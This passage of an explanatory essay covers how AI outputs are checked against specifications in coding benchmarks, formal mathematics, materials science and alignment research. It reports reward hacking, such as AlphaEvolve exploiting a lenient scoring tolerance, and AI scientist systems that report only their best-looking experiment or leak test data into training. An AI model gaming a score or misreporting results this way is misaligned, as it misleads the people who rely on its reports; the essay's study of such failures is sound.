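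Tan had another model rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that it judged reasonably faithful, not too revealing of the answer and not too easy. A new training run on these tasks peaked at an average reward of only 0.25 and ended at 0.10. Because the filter also removed easy tasks, the lower reward does not show how much of the earlier success was reward hacking.

### Checking the specification

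A proof checker can detect errors in an AI's program, but not a specification that is too weak. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write Dafny specifications, addresses this with incorrect input-output pairs that a good specification should reject. For sorting, one such pair would be the input 3, 1, 2 and an empty list as the output. The method rewards a model according to the share of these pairs that its specification rejects.

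These examples come from an existing program, which gives the method a standard for what is impossible. When the program does not exist yet, the examples must come from elsewhere. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes them from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Contestants there can submit inputs designed to break one another's programs, so the site has a large collection of difficult cases that people devised to expose real mistakes.

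Agarwal and colleagues gave six AI models 581 contest problems in ordinary language and asked for a formal specification of each. A specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Their paper illustrates the four possible mistakes with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, and returning −1 if the number is absent.

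| Mistake in the specification | Example that exposes it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a list without repeats | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid list | The proof covers too few lists |
| Accepts unsorted lists | 3, 2, 3 is not a valid list | A correct program may fail the check |
| Never allows the answer −1 | 24 does not occur in the list above | A correct program fails the check |
| Allows any position of the number | 20 occurs at position 3, but first at 1 | A wrong program can pass |

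Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, writing specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1%, and three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Without the tests that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model could write a program that passed the tests for 153 of them (82%). This seems to contradict the usual hope that saying what one wants is easier than producing it. But the model wrote its programs in Python, which is far more common than Verus, so the language may explain some of the difference. The comparison also leaves out the problems for which the specification was right. Still, it shows that a model can solve a problem without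 being able to state exactly what counts as a solution.

The model also could not reliably check its own specifications. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that their tests had shown to be wrong. It approved 49, a false acceptance rate of 26%.

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of evaluating a generated specification. It used 350 tasks in Lean and a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with four sets of prompts and tools. On the larger group of 189 tasks, between 85% and 96% of the model's attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed. Passing this check is weak evidence that a specification is right, since an incomplete specification of sorting, such as "the output is in ascending order", also passes.

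Comparing a specification with an expert's version doesn't reveal much more about whether it is correct. One task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. The expert's version required the output to be an ascending permutation of the list without its duplicates. The model's version required an ascending list with no repeats and the same members as the input. The two specifications are equivalent, but an automatic proof search failed to show this.

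The expert's reference specification can also be wrong. In a task about the area of a triangle, a misplaced condition made the reference accept any answer unless the base was zero. For a triangle with base 2 and height 3, it would accept an area of 999, while the model's specification correctly required 3. A score based on agreement with the reference would have counted this difference against the model.

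Nair and colleagues also built a small example to show what tests of outputs can miss. The task is to return any whole number greater than x. Their specification has the right postcondition but a precondition that no input can meet. It got a perfect score on their output tests, accepting every correct output and rejecting every wrong one, but it accepted none of the required inputs. A program could therefore return anything and still pass verification. They built this case by hand, so it does not show how often models make the mistake.

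The attempt to measure real mistakes was hampered by errors in the testing software. Of 756 attempts on the larger group of tasks, 185 passed the tests, 469 did not, and the rest produced no result. But 357 of the 469 apparent failures coincided with errors in the testing software, and the other 112 lacked enough evidence to confirm that the specification was wrong. The results are therefore better evidence about how hard it is to evaluate specifications than about how well GPT-5.6 Sol writes them.

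### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Few programmers write formal specifications. Most describe what they want in ordinary language and use tests to check the result. Each test gives an input and the expected behaviour, so a set of tests specifies what the program should do in only a few cases. A program meant to sort lists could pass three tests by storing the three answers.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, works this way. It contains 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a fix that passes held-out tests, which it never sees. Hiding the tests doesn't make them check anything more. If they don't cover readability, a model can pass them with code that is hard to read and maintain.

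The evaluator METR has twice studied whether code that passes tests is also fit to merge, meaning good enough for a project's maintainers to add to their code. In 2025 it examined one model's work on 18 large tasks. Its staff reviewed four changes that passed the tests, and none was fit to merge.

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the reported problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

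The human check is noisy, since the rate was only 68% even though other maintainers had once accepted all 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

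The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, which means that the tests missed wrong behaviour. They rejected others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such code may work, but people who report a problem rarely specify how the fix should be written. A regular contributor knows the project's conventions without being told, much as the worker with the boxes knows not to break a vase.

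The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the faults. But the comparison also helps the models, because METR told the maintainers not to mind if a change came without its own tests.

AI Beat (2026) describes an attempt to put more of the maintainers' standards into a benchmark, FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building tasks. Each task comes with a maintainer's list of criteria, such as whether the code behaves correctly and whether the change breaks anything else. Writing down what "fit to merge" means for this limited set of tasks therefore took more than 800 hours of expert work.

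### Tests that ask for something else

Tests can also reject good programs. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific details that the description left open. One task was to add support for a certain kind of label to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that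 had fixed three.

A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original solution. One task required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling roughly which version of the software had introduced it. This was possible only because someone had already solved the problem and published the answer, which a user with a new problem cannot count on.

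METR's results make the tests look less strict. The maintainers in its study reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one of 27 problems. But OpenAI had chosen its tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and faulty tests should be most common among such tasks. METR's check was also small and covered only three projects.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, led it to estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, some checked for unstated requirements, and some checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Some task descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

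By then, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests checked too little, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had seen the solution.

OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to where the tasks came from. The maintainers had worked out what they wanted in long conversations, and they wrote the tests to check one particular change. Neither the description nor the tests were meant to tell a stranger everything a good solution needs.

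### What newer models have changed

Newer models are much better at writing programs that meet a given specification. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although the broken tasks make both figures unreliable. Bursuc and colleagues report that, of 782 Dafny programs that needed proofs, the share AI could verify rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year, though the later figure combines the successes of several models.

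It is less clear how much the gap between the specification and the user's intention has narrowed. In METR's study, the main difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 was that fewer of Opus 4's code changes failed the tests and more had poor code quality as their only fault. Code quality then improved with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But across all five models, test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' scores. That would mean the gap was widening, but the difference was barely significant and largely disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so these results may not describe the models people use now.

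Newer models can also help find faults in a specification. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied why earlier attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers who examined the same suspicious cases found 249. They differed most on tests that check too little. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this as the main fault more often than any other, against 4.1% for the review with AI agents. Such tests are especially dangerous for someone who relies on the result, because an incomplete program passes them and she has no reason to look further.

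## Specifying goals in mathematics and laboratory science

When an AI-written program disappoints its user, it is often hard to tell whether the specification was wrong or the tests were too weak. These failures are easier to tell apart in mathematics and laboratory science. A mathematician can have a computer check every step of a proof, but the proof may establish a different statement from the one she cares about. A chemist may ask the right question, such as whether a powder contains a compound nobody has made before, and get the wrong answer because of a faulty measurement.

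### What a proof checker certifies

The mathematician Thomas Hales spent years having a computer check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking a proof this way takes so many steps that a computer normally does it.

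Someone who writes a formal proof in Lean supplies definitions, a statement and a proof. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a library that human experts review. Lean then checks that the statement, under those definitions, follows from a few axioms. As with programs, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the English sentence in the paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

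aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The mistake does little harm, because no proof of the statement will pass the checker.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone excludes zero but accidentally also requires a = b. The theorem then becomes the claim that 2aⁿ never equals cⁿ, which is true because the nth root of 2 is irrational. A good student could prove that in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof. An AI told to prove "Fermat's Last Theorem" from this file would succeed without proving what Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s.

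A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper with Lean code would be wrong about one in eight of them.

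An expert can usually read the statement easily, but not when it depends on ideas that Mathlib lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions in the theorem's statement take about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

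According to the same post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is useful evidence because if a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably omit a real one, making the theorem false and unprovable. But the proof would not reveal a definition loose enough to let in extra groups, since the theorem would still be true and perhaps easier to prove.

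### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

wherever this sum settles down to a finite value, and which has a standard extension to other complex numbers s. Bernhard Riemann discovered that the function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. His hypothesis of 1859, in the form Mathlib gives it, says that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The exception for 1 is a technicality. The function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

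On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written by hand, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though nobody could have read it all by then.

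They checked four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is right. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
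4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check guards against errors in Lean itself, which has had at least one bug that could let it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran them on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

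The first and third checks concern the specification, and they were easy because other people had already done the work. Loeffler and Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), sixteen months before the proof appeared, so neither they nor the experts who vetted the statement could have adjusted it to fit the proof. Mathematicians had been using the hypothesis for well over a century, so they agreed on what it meant. Alpöge could therefore delegate the search with a specification a few lines long.

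Even running the check can require an unusually powerful computer. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Xena's author to look at it. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The Riemann proof lacks an explanation. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, is still waiting for an explanation. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects the route to rigorous human understanding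 to be arduous. It says its prize rules are based on correctness and on the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

So it matters what the person who delegated the problem wanted. Someone who needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, perhaps because another result depends on it, has what she needs. A number theorist who hoped the proof would teach her something about primes has very little of what she wanted so far. She could not have put "and explain why" into the Lean statement, because Lean has no definition of an explanation.

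### Which theory did OpenAI construct?

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, announced in late October 2026, raised a question that the Riemann proof did not. Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with the quantum version for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The Clay problem requires that proof and also a proof that the theory has a property called a mass gap, which OpenAI's October proof did not cover.

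A theorem that something exists is only as strong as the list of properties the thing must have. If the list is too short, something other than the intended object will fit it. The woman with the hot bedroom had the same problem when she asked for any machine that brought the thermometer down to 24 °C. In physics, a theory of particles that pass through one another without interacting satisfies the usual axioms for a quantum field theory, so satisfying those axioms isn't enough to make something a Yang–Mills theory.

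Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem, therefore requires more than the axioms. The theory must be non-trivial, and its behaviour at very short distances must agree with what physicists already calculate. But the description is in English and leaves some room for judgement, so anyone who wants a computer to check a proof must first turn the description into exact conditions.

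A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined OpenAI's claimed proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. In its second statement, on 3 November, the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). By 25 November it had concluded that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

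The outcome was good for OpenAI, but experts took weeks to reach it. As Douglas and colleagues put it, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. One of the five committee members, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the problem, but the committee still had to work out, after the candidate proof arrived, what test would be sufficient.

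They also concluded that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on. No proof checker could have found this. Lean records which earlier theorems a proof uses, but if an AI takes an idea from a paper and proves everything again from scratch, the code contains no trace of the paper. People usually want research to produce something new, and judging whether a result is new, and how much of it is, requires someone who knows the literature.

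The committee withheld the proof during its work, which frustrated many mathematicians, as Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is valuable because a result can then come out with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they have suspended delays to releases until physicists have openly discussed who should set such a policy, and they released the rest of OpenAI's material with each item marked as unassessed.

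### An easier version of an Erdős problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, on a formal version of problem 124. Aristotle found a proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. The problem had been open for about thirty years, but the version Aristotle solved was much easier than the one specialists had been working on.

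The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. Take 3, 4 and 7, and write out the powers of each:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum that uses each entry at most once. It requires the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, to add up to at least 1. Here the bases are 3, 4 and 7, so the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

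With the 1s included, the answer takes a paragraph. Suppose we use the entries in order from smallest to largest, and x is next. For each base d, the entries used so far add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the smallest power of d not yet used. Since dᵐ is at least x, this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, these sums total at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So if the entries used so far can make every number up to their total, including x extends that range without leaving a gap. Repeating this step makes every whole number, including the small ones.

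Without the 1s, the argument fails immediately, because the smallest entry is 3 and no sum equals 1 or 2. No sum equals 5, 6 or 8 either. Larger numbers may still all be reachable, but proving it takes much more work. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li conjectured this harder version in 1996. They also required that the bases share no common factor, because sums of powers of even numbers such as 4, 6 and 8 are always even.

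Aristotle's proof did not address the harder version. When Erdős restated the problem in later papers, he left out the condition about common factors and did not make clear whether 1 counted as a power. The website followed those papers, and the Lean version followed the website, so a mistake in translating the problem into Lean does not explain the gap. Erdős may have meant the easy question, though it seems unlikely that he would have kept asking it if he had noticed how short the answer was.

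In this case, the proof's simplicity revealed the problem. When a short argument settles a question that experts thought was hard, one should reread the statement before accepting the result. Some old problems have short solutions that everyone missed, so a short proof is only a reason to check. This test also won't help much with a proof of 17 million lines, since nobody can tell by looking at it whether the statement was easier to prove than it should have been.

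### Scores with loopholes

Many problems in mathematics involve finding the best object of some kind, such as the largest shape that fits round a corner, and the goal is usually specified as a score. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs that construct such objects, the system scores the results, and the model modifies the programs that did best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 problems. Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, has described how readily AlphaEvolve exploited errors in the scoring code.

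One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers normally store decimals to limited precision, so the first version of the score accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point. If several corners lie within a millionth of a millimetre of one another, their distances from any other corner differ by at most that much, so the score counted them as equal.

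The people who wrote the score knew exactly what "equal" meant. The mathematical question was right, but the error came from how the computer measured the answer, so the case is closer to a faulty instrument than to the Erdős problem. One remedy is to compute with exact numbers instead of rounded decimals, which leaves no tolerance to exploit.

For other problems, the team made the score deliberately pessimistic. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can slide round a right-angled corner in a corridor. If the score checks the sofa's position only at certain moments, the sofa can pass through a wall between checks. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for variations of the problem.

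Like the stricter cooler test, a pessimistic score rejects some good candidates, but it never counts any part of a sofa that would hit the wall. The team still had to put considerable effort into each score. It could recognise the loopholes partly because a polygon with all its corners in one place immediately looks wrong in a picture.

### True statements that nobody needs

A theorem can be stated and checked perfectly and still not be worth proving. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had already chosen as a goal. It matters for an AI told to "discover some interesting mathematics", since anyone can produce true statements without limit. For example, *Flood and Harvest* presents an equation that a short script generated and a computer verified. It contains π, the golden ratio, the zeta function and an infinite sum, but simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2.

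The paper, from June 2026, proves a theorem under the heading "Verification is not taste". Let F be the set of all statements that a proof checker accepts, and let H be the valuable ones among them. An AI can use the checker to test any statement. It also sees examples of valuable statements, which represent the published literature, but it gets no description of H. The goal is for the AI to eventually be able to produce all the valuable statements it has not yet seen, and nothing else.

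By the theorem, a checker does not help with this goal once the AI knows F. Suppose one possible H contains only theorems about primes and another contains only theorems about knots, and both lie within F. The checker gives the same answers whichever H is the right one. For instance, it accepts a proof about knots in both cases. However many questions the AI asks the checker, it can tell the two apart only from the examples.

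The checker does help with the more modest goal of producing every valuable statement and no false ones. An AI with a checker can do this by producing everything in F, while for some collections of possible Hs, no AI without one can. With the checker, the unwanted statements are useless rather than false, which is an improvement, although someone still has to sort through them.

The paper also shows that an AI can be sure of covering more of the valuable statements if it is allowed to keep producing trivial ones. Suppose the literature contains a share α of all valuable statements. In the worst case the paper analyses, an AI allowed only finitely many trivial statements can be sure of covering a share of at most α/2, while one allowed infinitely many can reach 1 − α/2. If α is 60%, these limits are 30% and 70%. The AI can reach the higher limit even if trivial statements are very rare, for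 example 1,000 among the first million outputs, but it can never stop producing them altogether.

These results are about what is possible after unlimited time, with H fixed in advance, and they are little help in judging how much taste a particular AI has. Language models learn from a lot of writing in which mathematicians say what they find interesting, and that writing counts as examples in the theorem's sense. The theorem rules out one hope, that a system trained only against a proof checker would learn from the checker which theorems people care about.

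### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Laboratory scientists cannot check their claims by logic alone. In November 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became the best-known AI system for making materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

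The process worked as follows:

1. Computer calculations predicted compounds that should be stable, and the team chose 58 as targets.
2. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures for each one.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and put the product into an X-ray machine.
4. Software identified what was in the product. If the target made up more than half of it by weight, the attempt counted as a success.
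5. If it did not, another algorithm proposed a different recipe.

The fourth step was the checker. A crystal consists of regularly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays with wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart at the angle θ that satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ.

Each compound therefore has its own pattern of peaks. Nobody had measured patterns for the targets, so the software compared the product's pattern with ones it calculated from the predicted structures. It then adjusted the details until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement, and estimated how much of each compound was present.

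Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. Many of the automated fits were poor, and in some cases a different, known compound explained the pattern better. Their more interesting objection was that the calculations ignored disorder by assuming that each metal in a compound sits in its own fixed positions. In real crystals, similar metals often share the same positions at random, and the result is frequently a material that chemists already know. By their count, this problem affected about two thirds of the claimed successes.

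A simplified example shows how X-rays can miss the difference. Suppose a crystal has layers 2 Å apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and the X-rays have a wavelength of 1.54 Å. The formula gives a peak at θ = 22.6°. If chromium and iron are mixed at random in every layer, the layers are alike on average, and this is the peak at the lowest angle. If layers of chromium alternate with layers of iron, the pattern repeats only every 4 Å, which adds a peak at θ = 11.1°.

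The extra peak is the evidence for the ordered compound, but it is very faint. X-rays scatter from electrons, and chromium has 24 while iron has 26. At the main peak, scattering from the chromium and iron layers adds together, and the strength is proportional to (26 + 24)² = 2,500. At the extra peak, it nearly cancels, and the strength is proportional to (26 − 24)² = 4. Leaving aside other atoms and various corrections, the peak that distinguishes the new compound from the known one is about 600 times weaker than the peak they share. Software that rewards a good overall fit will therefore give almost the same score whether or not the extra peak is there.

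An experienced chemist would have been suspicious before taking the measurement, because chromium and iron are similar enough to swap places easily. The A-Lab's targets included no warning about this. The intended goal, "make a compound that nobody has made", had at least four parts, and the X-ray machine could help with only some of them.

| Part of the goal | What the A-Lab had to go on |
|---|---|
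| The product contains mostly the target | An automated fit to X-ray peaks, often a poor one |
| The atoms are arranged as predicted | The same fit, which is weak evidence when the metals are similar |
| The target is stable | A calculation that assumed an ordered crystal |
| Nobody has made it before | Databases and publications, which may list it under another structure |

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that the paper was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he stood by the claim that the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software had. This is a large concession, because the system uses the software's analysis to decide by itself whether to stop or try again.

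The A-Lab's robots did run for 17 days and produce crystalline powders, many of them containing the right elements, which was an achievement in automation. But given the critique, the count of 41 new compounds can't be treated as established. If Leeman and colleagues are right about every product, none of the 58 targets yielded a new compound, and the A-Lab accepted 41 of them, a false acceptance rate of 71%.

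The case only partly fits the idea of a right question and a faulty measurement. Better software for fitting X-ray patterns would correct the first error, and other measurements can help determine how the atoms are arranged. Neutrons, for instance, scatter from nuclei instead of electrons and can often distinguish metals that are neighbours in the periodic table. But neither method would, on its own, have revealed that a disordered version of the target had been in the literature for decades.

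### Proteins that bind

The main measurement for designed proteins, whether they bind to their target, is more direct. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a common first step in developing one is to design a new protein that binds to a chosen target. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026), general-purpose models designed such binders for five targets, and specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound.

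An 11% success rate is quite good for a generator when the laboratory can test many designs at once, though it would be terrible for a checker. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 26 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one binder. Some targets are much harder than others and would require testing more designs.

"Binds" is itself a matter of degree. If K is the concentration of the designed protein at which half of the target molecules have one attached, then at concentration c the share with one attached is

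c / (c + K).

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a protein with a K of 10 nanomolar occupies half of the target, while one with a K of 1,000 nanomolar occupies about 1%. Both may show up as binders in a test that uses a high enough concentration, so the number of binders depends on where the experimenters set the threshold. Some proteins also stick to almost anything, so these experiments need controls with unrelated targets.

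A strong and specific binder meets only the first requirement for a medicine. It also has to attach where it changes what the target does, reach the right tissue, last long enough in the blood, avoid provoking the immune system, and make patients better. BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, estimated from trials between 2011 and 2020 that only 7.9% of drugs entering human trials win approval, and those drugs had already passed far more tests than a binding measurement.

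Binding is still a reasonable proxy. A protein meant to block a target is useless if it doesn't attach to it, so testing for binding removes most bad designs cheaply. Like other proxies, binding becomes misleading in a long search for the highest score. The tightest binder out of 10,000 designs may score well because it is greasy and sticks to other proteins too. OpenAI's claim was about designing binders, which is what the experiment measured.

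### When the AI also chooses the measurement

At the A-Lab and in OpenAI's experiment, people decided in advance what would count as success. So-called AI scientist systems also make that decision. They propose a hypothesis, choose the data and the measure of success, run the experiments and write the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two such open-source systems for machine learning research in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*.

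They looked for four errors that people also make: choosing benchmarks that are easy for the method, letting information from the test data leak into the training, using an unsuitable measure of success, and running many experiments but reporting the one with the best-looking test result. These errors are rarely visible in a finished paper, so they built controlled tasks to isolate each one. They found several of the errors in the two systems, some more serious than others.

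The last error is a form of best-of-N selection that the reader can't see. Suppose a system tries 20 variations of a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The paper will then describe only that variation, with correct numbers and a correctly computed significance test, so a reviewer who checks every figure will find nothing wrong.

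Luo and colleagues found that reviewers detect such errors much better when they also have the code and complete logs of what the system did. If the log shows 20 experiments and the paper reports one, the problem is easy to see. They recommend that journals and conferences require these records with AI-generated research. Reviewers would have more to read, but they could follow most of it without being able to invent the method themselves. Requiring such records would have helped less with the A-Lab, where the software's records were complete but a chemist still had to know that chromium and iron swap places.

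## Alignment research with an agreed score

Some AI scientist systems choose their own measure of success, but people can set the measure themselves and delegate only the search. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme ran two experiments of this kind in 2026, both on alignment research. They fixed a score in advance, gave it to agents built on Claude, and left the agents to find methods that raised it. Such a task is *outcome-gradable*, meaning that one agreed measurement shows how well it has gone.

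### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment concerned a problem people will face if they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of their corrections will be wrong, and a system that imitates them faithfully will learn the mistakes too. *Weak-to-strong supervision* is a way to study this problem on a small scale. A weak language model stands in for the people and labels examples, often wrongly. Researchers then train a stronger model on those labels and hope it becomes more accurate than the weak one.

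Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). Let W be the weak teacher's accuracy on a test, S the strong student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

If the teacher gets 60% right and the student could get 80% with correct labels, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. Researchers need correct labels to calculate PGR, so they can only use it where somebody already knows the answers.

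The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher was a small open Qwen model and the student was about eight times larger. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student had a lot of room to improve, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each could write code and train models in its own isolated computing environment, and all nine shared their findings on a forum. The correct labels were on a separate server. An agent sent its student's predictions there and got a PGR back.

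Two of the authors had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 0.23 gets 64.6% right, and one with 0.97 gets 79.4%. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, including computing. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August experiment, $18,000 would buy 120 hours of human work, roughly what two people do in seven eight-hour days. So the two efforts cost about the same, though the agents were free to invent new methods and the people only tuned existing ones.

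Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports how two of the agents' methods did on new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. According to Wen and colleagues, this method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

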